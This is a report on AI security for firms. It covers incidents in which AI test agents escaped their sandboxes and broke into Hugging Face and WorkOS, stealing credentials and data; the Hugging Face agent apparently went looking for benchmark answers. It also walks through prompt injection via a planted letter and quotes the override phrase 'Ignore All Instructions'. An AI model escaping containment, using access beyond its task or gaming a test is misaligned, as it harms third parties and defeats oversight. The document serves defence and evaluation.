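Reports of agents exceeding their tasks also come from AI developers. Mills reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, logged 19 unsanctioned actions across five major labs in 2026. This figure counts only known cases and comes without a total number of tasks, so it is little guide to how often an ordinary firm's agent will do the same.

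### Intrusions carried out by AI agents

In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could attack software. OpenAI (2026) says it had made the models less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters it uses in its public products. The agent escaped its test environment and reached the internet. Both companies believe it then went to Hugging Face to find the benchmark's solutions.

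Hugging Face runs software that automatically processes the datasets people upload. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in this software, first to read files on the machine, including secrets and access tokens, and then to run code. From there, the agent took control of the underlying server, collected more credentials and moved through several internal systems.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. The damage to customers was small by comparison. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the benchmark, though it also read some operational records of searches.

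The malicious dataset used against Hugging Face exploited weaknesses in conventional software, without prompt injection, and a skilled person could have exploited them too. Elastic, which sells detection software, calls the route "familiar" and says its existing rules already watch for the behaviour at each stage. Elastic has an interest in saying so, but Hugging Face's account supports the point about the route. The speed was new, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". An agent can test more routes than a person and replace a failed one sooner, and it leaves far more evidence to read.

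Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with AI. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. It then had AI agents go through the log of the attacker's actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it first tried for this refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Running it on the company's own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

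OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side. But according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the team learned that OpenAI's agent was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's review later found that the agent had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. The agent used two of those accounts as a relay and a data store, and only read from the other two.

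Few firms host datasets for the public, but many process files from strangers. The insurer opens scanned letters, spreadsheets and photographs all day. Several lessons carry over:

- Keep secrets off the machine that opens the files. At Hugging Face, the processing machine held tokens that an intruder could use elsewhere. The insurer's file reader needs to receive a file and return text, and its account should be able to do nothing else.
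- Turn off features that let a file point to other files or run code. They exist for convenience, and a claimant's spreadsheet doesn't need them.
- Replace the machine often, ideally after each file, so that an intruder cannot stay on it.
- Don't rely only on blocking connections to unknown addresses. The agent sent its results out through Hugging Face's own public service, which such a block would have allowed.
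- Make sure that a serious alert reaches someone at the weekend. The intrusion ran from Thursday to Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.
- Choose a model for investigations in advance and check that it will read attack logs.

The first three are cheap for a new system but can be expensive for an old one, because people will have built other processes around the shared machine.

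Another test agent got into WorkOS, which makes login and user-management software, in October. A researcher told the company that his agent, built on an attack-testing framework called ARTEX, had escaped its test environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026), the agent reached an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and took customer records. WorkOS can't easily verify that the researcher meant no harm, but its duties to its customers are much the same whether or not he did. The main fix was to remove public access to the tool, which a firm should do to guard against human attackers as well as agents.

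Intruders can also get in through connections built for customers' AI assistants. Mittwald, a German web hosting company, runs a server that lets customers manage their websites through an assistant. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that an attacker exploited a flaw in this server and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald did not notice for eight days. The company says the attacker used AI, but its only evidence is that some steps were seconds apart, and an ordinary script would be just as fast. A firm that offers such a server should test it as thoroughly as its login page.

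### Poisoning, inversion and cost attacks

Researchers have studied data poisoning for years, yet well-documented cases inside ordinary firms are very hard to find. About 12 firms in IBM's 2025 study named it as a cause of an AI-related breach, but the details are not public. Most firms may be poor targets, since they rent their models and have no training data to poison. Poisoning is also hard to notice, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. A firm that trains its own models should at least record where each batch of data came from, so that it can remove a bad batch and retrain.

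There is little public evidence about model inversion, but IBM put the average cost of a breach involving it at $6 million in 2026, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The $6 million average must come from a small number of cases, because no cause in the 2026 study applied to more than about 34 firms, and about 19 named inversion the year before. A couple of expensive breaches can therefore account for the gap. If 18 of 20 firms lost $5 million each and two lost $15 million, the average would be $6 million, but without those two it would be $5 million.

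It is also unclear how respondents knew that inversion was the cause, because an attacker who extracts training data by asking the model questions leaves only those questions in the log. The simplest protection for a firm that trains a model on its own records is to leave out any data the model doesn't need.

An attacker may also run up a firm's AI bill on purpose. The firm pays for each token its public chatbot reads or writes, so someone can send long requests that demand long answers. Unlike reselling access to a model, this doesn't require a stolen key. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030, 80% of organisations with public-facing AI will have experienced such a "cost exhaustion attack", but its announcement gives no figure for how many have experienced one so far.

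Suppose a long answer from the insurer's website chatbot costs five cents. A script that requests 20 a second would cost the insurer $1 a second, or $86,400 a day. A daily spending limit caps the loss, but an attacker can then shut down the chatbot for everyone by using up the limit. The insurer would do better to limit each visitor's use and the length of each answer first, and keep the overall limit as a last resort.

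### Signs in the logs

Each of these incidents leaves different traces, and most of the traces can also have an innocent explanation.

| Incident | Signs to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A tool call that the user's request doesn't explain, soon after the agent read outside text; web addresses with long strings at the end | A request from earlier in the conversation; tracking links in newsletters |
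| Attempts to find an injection flaw | A new account submits and withdraws many similar messages | A customer struggling with a form |
| Agent exceeding its task | An error, then a search for credentials or a first-ever deletion; a staging task that contacts production | A developer who has moved a settings file |
| Intrusion by an agent | Thousands of steps seconds apart, with quick changes of approach after failures; a file processor reading secrets | An ordinary script or a software update |
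| Poisoning | One source supplies an unusual share of a label; errors cluster around one pattern | A real change in the data |
| Model inversion | One account sends many near-identical questions or asks for exact text | Automated quality tests |
| Cost attack | Spending per visitor rises while the number of visitors does not | A new feature that gives longer answers |

A single log entry is seldom enough to explain an incident. In the PocketOS case, Railway's system received a valid token and a valid command, just as it would have from an employee's script. Only the agent's log could show that the task was in staging and that nobody had asked for a deletion. A firm therefore needs records that connect the user's request, the text the agent read and the tool calls that followed. If the agent has its own account, investigators can also separate its actions from the user's.

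Alerts based on volume often come late. WorkOS noticed its intruder on 30 October through an unusually high number of queries to its customer database, the same day the agent copied records in bulk. The first unauthorised access came on 25 October. An alert for any new client using the sales tool might have given the company five more days to act. Such an alert would produce few false alarms on an internal tool with few regular users.

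## What an AI security platform does

Vendors increasingly combine controls over a firm's AI use into one product, called an AI security platform. Gartner (2025) put these platforms on its October list of strategic technology trends and defined them as "a unified way to secure third-party and custom-built AI applications". A public chatbot is a third-party application, and the fictional insurer's claims assistant is a custom-built one.

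Most platforms have two parts. Cato Networks, which sells one of these platforms, uses Gartner's terms for them. AI usage control covers the outside tools that staff use, and AI application security covers what the firm builds. Few products contain every component described below, and many firms already own some of the components under other names.

### Discovery and usage control

Discovery software looks for AI that the firm already uses. Network logs show which work computers contacted a chatbot's website, but usually not what an employee typed or whether the account was personal, because the browser encrypts the connection. A browser extension can record both because it reads the page before encryption. To find AI that developers have set up, the software connects to the firm's cloud accounts and lists the rented models, the agents and the outside applications that hold access tokens.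 According to *F5 in Talks to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity* (Faisal, 2026), the start-up Zenity also maps which data and tools each agent can reach and which permissions it has.

Discovery can miss AI use on employees' own phones. It can also miss an AI feature inside software that the firm approved years ago, because the feature may use the same web address as the rest of that software.

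Usage control applies rules to what discovery finds. It can allow a tool, warn the employee, remove customers' names from the text or block the request. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* quotes a Gartner prediction that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from staff breaking policy or AI misbehaving, rather than from malicious attacks. The prediction is a reason to have usage rules, but it is weak evidence about losses, because most of those transactions may do no harm.

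### Gateways and runtime filters

An AI gateway sits between a firm's programs and the models the firm rents. Each program would usually hold a key from the model's provider, but the gateway holds that key instead and gives each program its own key that works only at the gateway. The firm can then limit each program's spending, block requests to unapproved models and log every request. If someone steals one program's key, the firm can cancel it without disrupting the other programs.

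The gateway becomes a valuable target, because whoever breaks into it may get the provider keys and the logs. The gateway also can't check software that connects to a model directly, as many AI features in products a firm buys do.

A runtime filter inspects what goes into and comes out of a model, and sometimes the tool calls too. Filters use one or more of these methods:

- Pattern rules look for text of a known form. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, follows from the other digits by a formula, so a rule can dismiss nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Such rules take almost no time, but an attacker can get past a list of forbidden phrases by rewording.
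- A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of attacks and ordinary text. It gives each new text a score, and the firm chooses the score above which to block. A low threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work.
- A judge is a second language model that reads the user's request, the proposed action and a written policy, then decides whether they fit together. It can notice that an email contains nothing secret but is going to the wrong person. It is also the slowest and most expensive method, and it may read the same hostile text as the first model, so an attacker can try to fool both.

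Vendors often run the checks that need the least computing first and send only doubtful cases to a judge. A buyer should ask what happens when the filter fails or takes too long. If requests then go through unchecked, an attacker may try to overload the filter. If requests are blocked instead, an outage at the vendor also stops the firm's AI system.

### Checks before a system goes live

Scanners check downloaded models for instructions that would run code. Configuration checks compare the firm's settings with a list of rules to find faults such as a model server without a login or a token with access to a whole account. Some newer products also read the text that agents depend on. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AIR Security checks plug-ins, tool servers and "skills" (packaged instructions for an agent) for malicious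 instructions and excessive permissions. A clean result applies only to the version scanned, so the firm has to scan again after each update.

Automated red teaming attacks the running system. Software sends it a library of hostile prompts, often has a model rewrite the ones that fail, and uses rules or another model to decide which attacks worked. Dreadnode's platform has more than 100 intrusion techniques, tests the servers that connect agents to tools, and ranks its findings by severity, according to CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Such a tool can show that an attack works, but even if it finds none that do, untested attacks may still succeed.

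### Agent identity and governance records

Many agents act through an employee's account or a permanent token, so the systems they use can't identify who is acting or for what task. Agent identity means giving each agent its own account and short-lived credentials. When the insurer's assistant starts work on a claim, it sends a credential service a request naming the handler who asked and the claim it needs. The service checks the request against the firm's rules and issues a token that, for example, lets the assistant read only that claim for ten minutes. The claims database checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions before returning any data.

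A thief who stole that token an hour later could not use it, whereas the permanent tokens that Drift held for its customers still worked when an intruder found them. *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Gartner's prediction that by 2028, 25% of enterprise breaches will trace back to abuse of AI agents, because of unmanaged privileges and old-fashioned credentials. Gartner's announcement gives no current figure for comparison. The advice is sound even if the forecast is too high, because short-lived credentials also limit the damage from ordinary theft.

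However, the connected system has to support such narrow permissions, and PocketOS's hosting company did not. An attacker who controls an agent can also use its current token or request a new one in the agent's name. The credential service should therefore get the task description from the program that started the task, not from the model.

Governance records hold each AI system's purpose, owner, data, suppliers, approval and test results. They don't prevent incidents by themselves, but an investigator can use them to find out whom to call. According to *三道菜”看懂2027* (陶, 2026), Gartner's advice on agent identity includes naming a person responsible for each agent. If that person leaves the firm, someone else has to take over responsibility for the agent or switch it off.

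The table shows which components can affect which of the incidents described earlier. "Can affect" means the component could make the incident less likely or less harmful, not that it would reliably have stopped it.

| Component | Can affect | Cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Shadow AI; a forgotten model server | Use on a personal phone |
| Usage control | Staff pasting secret code into a chatbot, as at Samsung | A supplier keeping data that it promised to delete, as with Notion's chats |
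| AI gateway | Cost attacks; theft of a program's model key | A break-in at the model's provider |
| Runtime filter | Some prompt injections, jailbreaks and leaks of recognisable data | Stolen tokens used without the model, as with Drift |
| Model scanning and configuration checks | Code hidden in a model file; servers without logins | A well-hidden backdoor in the weights |
| Automated red teaming | Injection flaws, if the firm fixes what the test finds | Staff using unapproved tools |
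| Agent identity | The damage a hijacked or mistaken agent can do | Misuse of access that the task requires |
| Governance records | Slow responses; agents without an owner | The first moments of any attack |

### An employee's request, step by step

Suppose a claims handler tries to paste a customer's medical report into a public chatbot to get a plain summary. The platform's browser extension identifies the website and detects that the account is personal. It then checks the text on the handler's computer or sends a copy to the platform vendor to be checked. A pattern rule finds a policy number, a classifier labels the text as medical, and the extension blocks the paste and suggests the firm's own assistant. The platform stores the handler's name, the time, the website and the rule that applied. Some products can also store the text, which is rarely necessary.

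The handler pastes the report into the approved assistant instead. The gateway checks the login and the spending limit, and the filter replaces the customer's name with a placeholder before the model receives the report. The software then puts the name back into the answer. A second check looks for other customers' data before the answer appears.

According to CBINEWS, the start-up Fiddler says its filter models add less than 80 milliseconds to each request they check. Checking both the question and the answer would therefore take less than 160 milliseconds, which the handler would hardly notice. The second check can feel longer, though, because chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, and a filter that needs the whole answer has to hold everything back until the end.

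The loss of privacy is a larger drawback. Copies of the report may now be in the assistant's history, the gateway's log and the filter vendor's records, and each needs a deletion date. The browser extension can also read what staff write on other websites, including personal messages, unless the firm limits it to AI tools.

### An agent's action, step by step

Suppose a handler asks the assistant to summarise a claimant's letter and email the next steps. The letter contains hidden instructions for the assistant to fetch another customer's file and attach it.

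1. The credential service gives the assistant a token for this claim only. It records the handler, the claim and the expiry time.
2. The filter reads the letter before the model does. In this example the classifier gives it a harmless score, so the letter goes through. The platform stores the score and perhaps the letter.
3. The model follows the hidden text and asks for the other customer's file. The database refuses, because the token does not cover it. This check works however cleverly the attacker worded the letter.
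4. The model tries something else and attaches the firm's internal notes on the claimant's own file, which mention a suspicion of fraud. The token covers the notes, and the claimant's address is an approved one. Only a judge or a person reading the draft is likely to notice that the handler never asked for an attachment.
5. The log now links the request, the letter, the refused call and the draft. An alert on the refused call could lead someone to look before the email goes out.

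The fourth step is the difficult one for every product of this kind. Kunal Anand of F5, which sells software that manages and protects network traffic, describes a similar attack through a calendar invitation: "every step was permitted, but the intent was not followed" (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). He says that inspecting traffic is no longer enough and that a product needs information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. F5 has an interest in saying this, since it was announcing the purchase of a company that provides that information, but the insurer's letter supports his argument.

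Delay adds up faster for agents than for chatbots. If the assistant makes 20 tool calls and an 80-millisecond filter checks each call and each result, the filter adds 3.2 seconds. A judge that took one second per call would add another 20 seconds. A firm can avoid most of this delay by using the judge only for actions that are hard to reverse or that send data out.

Some platforms also let an administrator stop an agent. In November, CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, added an "AI Kill Switch" that shuts an agent down, cuts off its network access and prevents it from restarting. A person has to activate it, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds. It would be more useful against an intrusion that lasts for days.

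### What firms spend on securing AI

The market is small. In August 2026 Gartner forecast that spending on securing AI would reach $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027.

| Segment | 2026, $ million | 2027, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
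| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

The largest category in Gartner's forecast is "other", which makes up 48% of the total and is more than twice as big as application security, the category Gartner calls the largest. Gartner does not explain in its announcement what "other" contains, so nearly half of the forecast is hard to compare with any product a firm might buy. The four named segments together come to about $1.5 billion in 2026.

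In July 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that security spending would total $239.8 billion in 2026. That figure has since risen to $247.5 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Security vendors are outgrowing Gartner’s 12.7% forecast*. Securing AI accounts for about 1.1% of the newer figure.

Other published totals for "AI security" are much larger, including some from Gartner. Gartner (2026) forecast $51.3 billion for "AI cybersecurity" in 2026 and $86.0 billion in 2027. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) explains that this category also includes "AI-amplified security", meaning AI features inside tools that protect ordinary systems. If the August estimate of $2.8 billion uses the same definition, about 94% of the $51.3 billion is for AI-assisted defence.

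Some of that growth probably comes from relabelling existing spending. Gartner expects AI-enhanced products and services to rise from 20% of security spending in 2026 to 57% by 2030. A firm that renews its antivirus software after the maker adds an AI assistant may contribute to this growth without buying any new protection for its AI systems. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner also includes AI-amplified security in its general security total, so adding the two would count the same money twice.

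An earlier post on the same blog gives the wrong year for the split between the two kinds of spending. It lists $49 billion for AI-amplified security and $2.8 billion for securing AI in 2025, but Gartner's total for AI cybersecurity that year was only $25.9 billion, so the figures must refer to 2026.

### Large vendors buying start-ups

Security companies have built their platforms partly by buying start-ups. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which scans and tests models; Check Point bought Lakera, which makes runtime filters; and F5 bought CalypsoAI, which makes filters and red teaming tools. Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot.

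Several of the 2026 purchases concerned identity. SailPoint, which sells software for managing who may access what, bought Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). Cyera, a data security company, agreed to pay about $1 billion for Oasis Security, which manages the accounts and keys that agents use to reach company data. Dina (2026), in *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents*, called it the biggest deal in agent security so far.

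Other buyers wanted testing and monitoring. In November CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler and Dreadnode, for a combined $495 million according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026). CrowdStrike (2026) says Fiddler will let customers see what each agent did, understand why it acted and prove that it stayed within its task. Good logs can show what an agent read and did, but not necessarily what made it act, so CrowdStrike's promise to explain why an agent acted goes beyond what anyone can yet do reliably.

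F5 then agreed in December to buy Zenity for about $700 million. Zenity connects to the systems on which firms build their agents, so it can block an action only where those systems allow it. F5 inspects the traffic directly but has had little information about each agent's purpose. The companies plan to train Zenity's models of normal behaviour on data from the traffic F5 inspects. Customers should ask whether this will include their own traffic and whether they can refuse.

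The four 2026 deals with reported prices total about $2.4 billion, not far below Gartner's estimate of what all firms will spend on securing AI that year. The acquirers are evidently paying for expected growth, so they have a strong reason to persuade firms that they need the products.

For customers, the main risk is buying a platform that does not yet exist. F5 expects to complete its purchase in early 2027, and combining two products usually takes much longer than signing the deal. Consolidation can also undo a firm's attempt to spread its risk. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion, so a firm that chose one for its agents and the other for its network may soon depend on a single company for both.

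### A platform, separate tools or the provider's own controls

Model providers and cloud companies include some controls with their services, such as filters, spending limits and logs. These are quick to turn on and often cost little, and the customer's text does not have to go to another company. PointGuard AI says that cloud companies' filters typically cover only their own environments, which is a fair description even though the company sells an independent platform. If the insurer rents models from two providers, it may have to write each rule twice and search two logs after an incident. Relying on the provider also leaves the insurer with a single filter, which can fail, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

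Separate security products let a firm buy only what it lacks and replace one product at a time, but somebody has to connect them. If the usage control product and the gateway define confidential data differently, staff will find that the same paragraph is acceptable in one AI tool and forbidden in another, and they will learn to use the more permissive tool.

A platform can solve that problem if its parts work together. Palo Alto Networks' *Winning the AI Race Starts with the Right Security Platform* quotes Gartner's recommendation of a modular platform with a shared user interface, data model and content inspection engine. A vendor that built its platform by buying start-ups may offer one bill and one login page but still run several separate inspection engines. A buyer can check by asking the vendor to create one rule during the demonstration, such as "no medical data leaves the firm",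 and show it working in the browser, at the gateway and on an agent's tool call.

The platform also becomes part of the firm's supply chain. It may hold prompts, customer files and credentials for every connected system, so a break-in at the vendor could be worse than the Drift thefts. The firm should give the platform read-only access where possible, limit how long it keeps text, and restrict its tokens to the vendor's network addresses, as Okta did with Drift's tokens.

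A firm with one or two assistants from a single provider can often rely on the provider's controls and its own existing login system. Separate tools suit a firm with one clear gap, such as heavy use of public chatbots. A platform makes more sense once a firm runs agents on several companies' systems, because separate rules and logs then become hard to manage.

### Gartner's forecast and its newer list

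Gartner predicted in October 2025 that over 50% of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028. Gartner did not say in the announcement how many used one at the time or how it arrived at the number. The prediction could come true without many firms choosing such a platform if the security suites they already pay for add the features. Widespread use would not show that the products prevent incidents.

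Gartner's list for 2027, published in October 2026, no longer includes AI security platforms. 智东西's *Gartner发布2027十大技术趋势* (2026), a Chinese report, lists all ten trends, including AI agent identity. Gartner still covers AI security platforms and has scheduled a conference session on them for 8 December (Gartner, 2026). Its lists cover what firms should explore next, so a topic can drop off because it has become familiar.

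The newer choice fits the incidents better, since credentials were central to both the PocketOS and Drift cases. A firm may also be able to improve how it manages agents' identities without a new platform, by extending the software that already manages its employees' accounts.

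## Testing a platform before relying on it

A vendor can easily show its platform blocking attacks. A buyer also needs to know whether the platform would stop the incidents the firm is likely to have, and how much ordinary work it would block. Published evaluations of the same platform often disagree because the testers used different text, so a firm has to run its own test.

### Why most alarms are false

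A product's detection rate is the share of hostile requests it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it flags. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, depends on both rates and on how rare attacks are.

Suppose a firm's AI systems handle 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 50 are hostile. A filter detects 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

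- True alarms: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5
- False alarms: 999,950 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Precision: 47.5 / (47.5 + 9,999.5) ≈ 0.47%

About one alarm in 212 is real. The next table shows the effect of a lower false positive rate, assuming staff need five minutes to check each alarm.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Staff time a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.47% | 837 hours |
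| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.5% | 87 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 32% | 12 hours |

If the filter blocks whatever it flags, a 1% false positive rate stops 10,000 legitimate requests a day, and two or three attacks still get through. If it alerts staff instead, the firm needs more than 100 people to check the alarms, and they would probably stop reading carefully. Even at a 0.1% rate, checking the alarms takes 11 people. Perfect detection would add only 2.5 true alarms a day, so at this scale a buyer gains more from a lower false positive rate than from better detection.

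The figure of 50 hostile requests is a guess, as it would be in most firms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against faked audio and video, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack rates. With 500 hostile requests a day, the 1% filter's precision would be about 4.5%. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions. Suppose 10,000 of the daily requests would send data out or move money, and 40 of those are hostile. The same filter would raise 38 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 28%.

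Errors also add up within an agent's task. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of tool results, and the errors are independent, a task with 20 tool results has an 18% chance of being interrupted.

### A test in six steps

1. Write down the incidents the product must stop. The fictional insurer might list a hidden instruction that makes its assistant email another customer's file, and a handler pasting a medical report into a personal chatbot. Each needs its own kind of test. Yang and colleagues use fixed rules to find exposed servers but long adversarial conversations to test agents, since some weaknesses appear only when an agent is running. The firm should also set the pass marks now, before anyone has seen a result.

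2. Build a test set from the firm's own traffic. It should include the ordinary material most likely to cause false alarms. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), a testing company's plan for comparing commercial products, devotes eight of its 32 scenarios to this. They include security training material, 16-digit numbers that are not payment cards, and very long documents. For the attacks, testers can plant hostile text in copies of real letters and make a harmless edit to a second set of copies, which shows whether the filter reacts to the attack or to any change. The set has to be large: no false alarms in 300 legitimate requests shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real letters contain personal data, so the firm should remove it or agree terms with the vendor first.

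3. Measure before and after. Run the same attacks and the same ordinary tasks with and without the product, and count completed attacks, completed tasks, delay and cost. The run without the product is essential. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), researchers tried a selection of existing attacks on a recent model, and none succeeded even without a defence. Any product would have had a perfect score on that set while adding nothing. Each attack also needs several attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, made 25 attempts at each of five attacks on an agent running a 2024 model, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes. It is also worth doing a third run without the product but with narrower permissions for the assistant, since that may be the cheaper fix.

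4. Run the product in observe-only mode, in which it records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. A month is a sensible minimum, because month-end work can look unusual. Staff should check a random sample of the alarms to estimate precision. Sampling the traffic that raised no alarm is much less useful: at 50 attacks per million requests, 1,000 random requests would probably contain none. Planted attacks give a better estimate of what the product misses. The firm can then turn on blocking in one department, with a quick way to undo it.

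5. Let testers adapt to the product. Defences that do well against fixed test sets have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. The testers should be independent of the vendor, see the product's verdicts and have several days, working on a copy of the system with invented data. They will probably get through eventually. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models, in more than 250,000 attempts. The more useful results are how long the first success took and whether it led to an incident on the list from step 1.

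6. Test what happens when the product fails or someone switches it off. Cut its connection, slow it down and overload it. Check whether requests stop or go through unchecked, whether anyone gets an alert, and whether the logs continue. If the gateway holds the firm's only model keys, find out how staff would work without it. Then switch the filter off and repeat the attacks that it stopped, to see whether permissions alone would have contained them. According to SecurityBrief UK, the testing company NSS Labs also wants firms to plan for failures, stress and degraded performance.

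The firm should repeat at least the second and third steps after an upgrade. Two separate studies found that version 2 of a free filter from ProtectAI raised many more false alarms than version 1. On one company's contracts, the share of clean documents the filter flagged rose from 0.6% to 61%.

### What independent evaluations found

In the larger of those studies, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 downloadable filters on the text that agents receive from their tools. To get results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks without a model. One set was AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The other was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls again.

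The other study covers legal contracts, which an opposing party writes and could use to slip instructions to an AI reviewer. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested 11 filters on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They work at Ivo AI, which makes contract review software, so their employer is more a potential customer for these filters than a competitor.

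These are the results for six filters that appear in both studies:

| Filter | Clean AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | Clean commercial contracts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Horizon Labs | 0% | 82% | 100% | 15% |
| Wolf Defender | 3% | 74% | 91% | 5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2% | 69% | 58% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 60% | 2% | 53% | 9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 12% | 1% | 23% | 0.6% |
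| ProtectAI v2 | 69% | 0.5% | 10% | 61% |

The columns for clean tasks and contracts show results at each filter's default settings. For the attacks, Liu adjusted each filter to a 1% false positive rate. A buyer would have to make that adjustment in advance, with less information than Liu had.

Horizon Labs was clearly the best choice for agents, but it flagged about one clean contract in seven. The length of the contracts partly explains this, because Heimann and colleagues counted a contract as flagged if any section triggered the filter. Prompt Guard 2 rarely flagged clean contracts, but it also missed most of the planted instructions. Heimann and colleagues wrote five simple text rules for comparison, and no filter beat the rules on both detection and false alarms.

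Many of the false alarms were for obviously harmless text. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" its highest attack score, so the agent could not finish a harmless banking task. PIGuard had caught 95% of attacks on a third benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data included more than 1,100 examples from that benchmark. Liu concludes that a filter works on text that resembles its training data, and advises buyers to measure false alarms on their own agents' tool results.

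A filter can have the same problem despite a high overall score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a filter that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They chose difficult prompts, so the rate in normal use would be lower, but an insurer that sells cyber cover receives harmless text about security every day.

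The open-source tool LLM Guard has had especially inconsistent results:

- *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports that it caught every attack, with the most false positives of the three tools compared.
- Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, from a consultancy, reports that it passed every prompt as harmless. Filters from three cloud providers scored above 80% on F1 in the same test.
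- *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that, on a hard set of prompts and at a 1% false positive rate, it caught no attacks.

Different versions and settings probably explain some of this, but a buyer who read only one of the three would have misjudged the product.

Large general-purpose models did much better as judges of contracts. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean ones. Heimann and colleagues also tested a setup in which a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read everything and passed only the contracts it flagged to Opus. Together the two models caught 90% of the planted review instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. The catch rate would probably be lower in real use, because the same team wrote both the attacks and the judge's instructions, and the attacks did not adapt. Liu's judges, which were much smaller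 models, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on agents.

*SoK* (2025), a comparison of filters against jailbreaks, found that the same detector produced markedly fewer false positives when it checked the model's answer as well as the user's request. A buyer should test both settings if the product offers them.

### Signs of a poor test

A vendor's test report deserves little weight if it has any of these faults:

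- The vendor chose the attacks. The product may have trained on them or on very similar ones, as PIGuard had with BIPIA. Ask for the sources of the training data, and keep part of the firm's own test set secret.
- The report gives no false positive rate. "Accuracy" is no substitute: with 50 attacks in a million requests, a product that never raised an alarm would be 99.995% accurate.
- Nobody adapted the attacks to the product. The detection rate then describes only an attacker who gives up after the first refusal.
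- The report does not measure lost work. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 30% of AgentDojo's tool results, but that was enough to block 69% of the tasks.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it. The alternative is to assume that some hostile text will reach the model and restrict what can happen next. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models.

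At the insurer, the first model would receive the handler's request to summarise a claimant's letter and email the claimant, but not the letter. It would write a short program that fetches the letter, has it summarised, looks up the claimant's address and sends the email. The second model reads the letter and writes the summary but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the firm's rules before making it. Hidden text in the letter can still corrupt the summary but cannot add a step that opens another customer's file.

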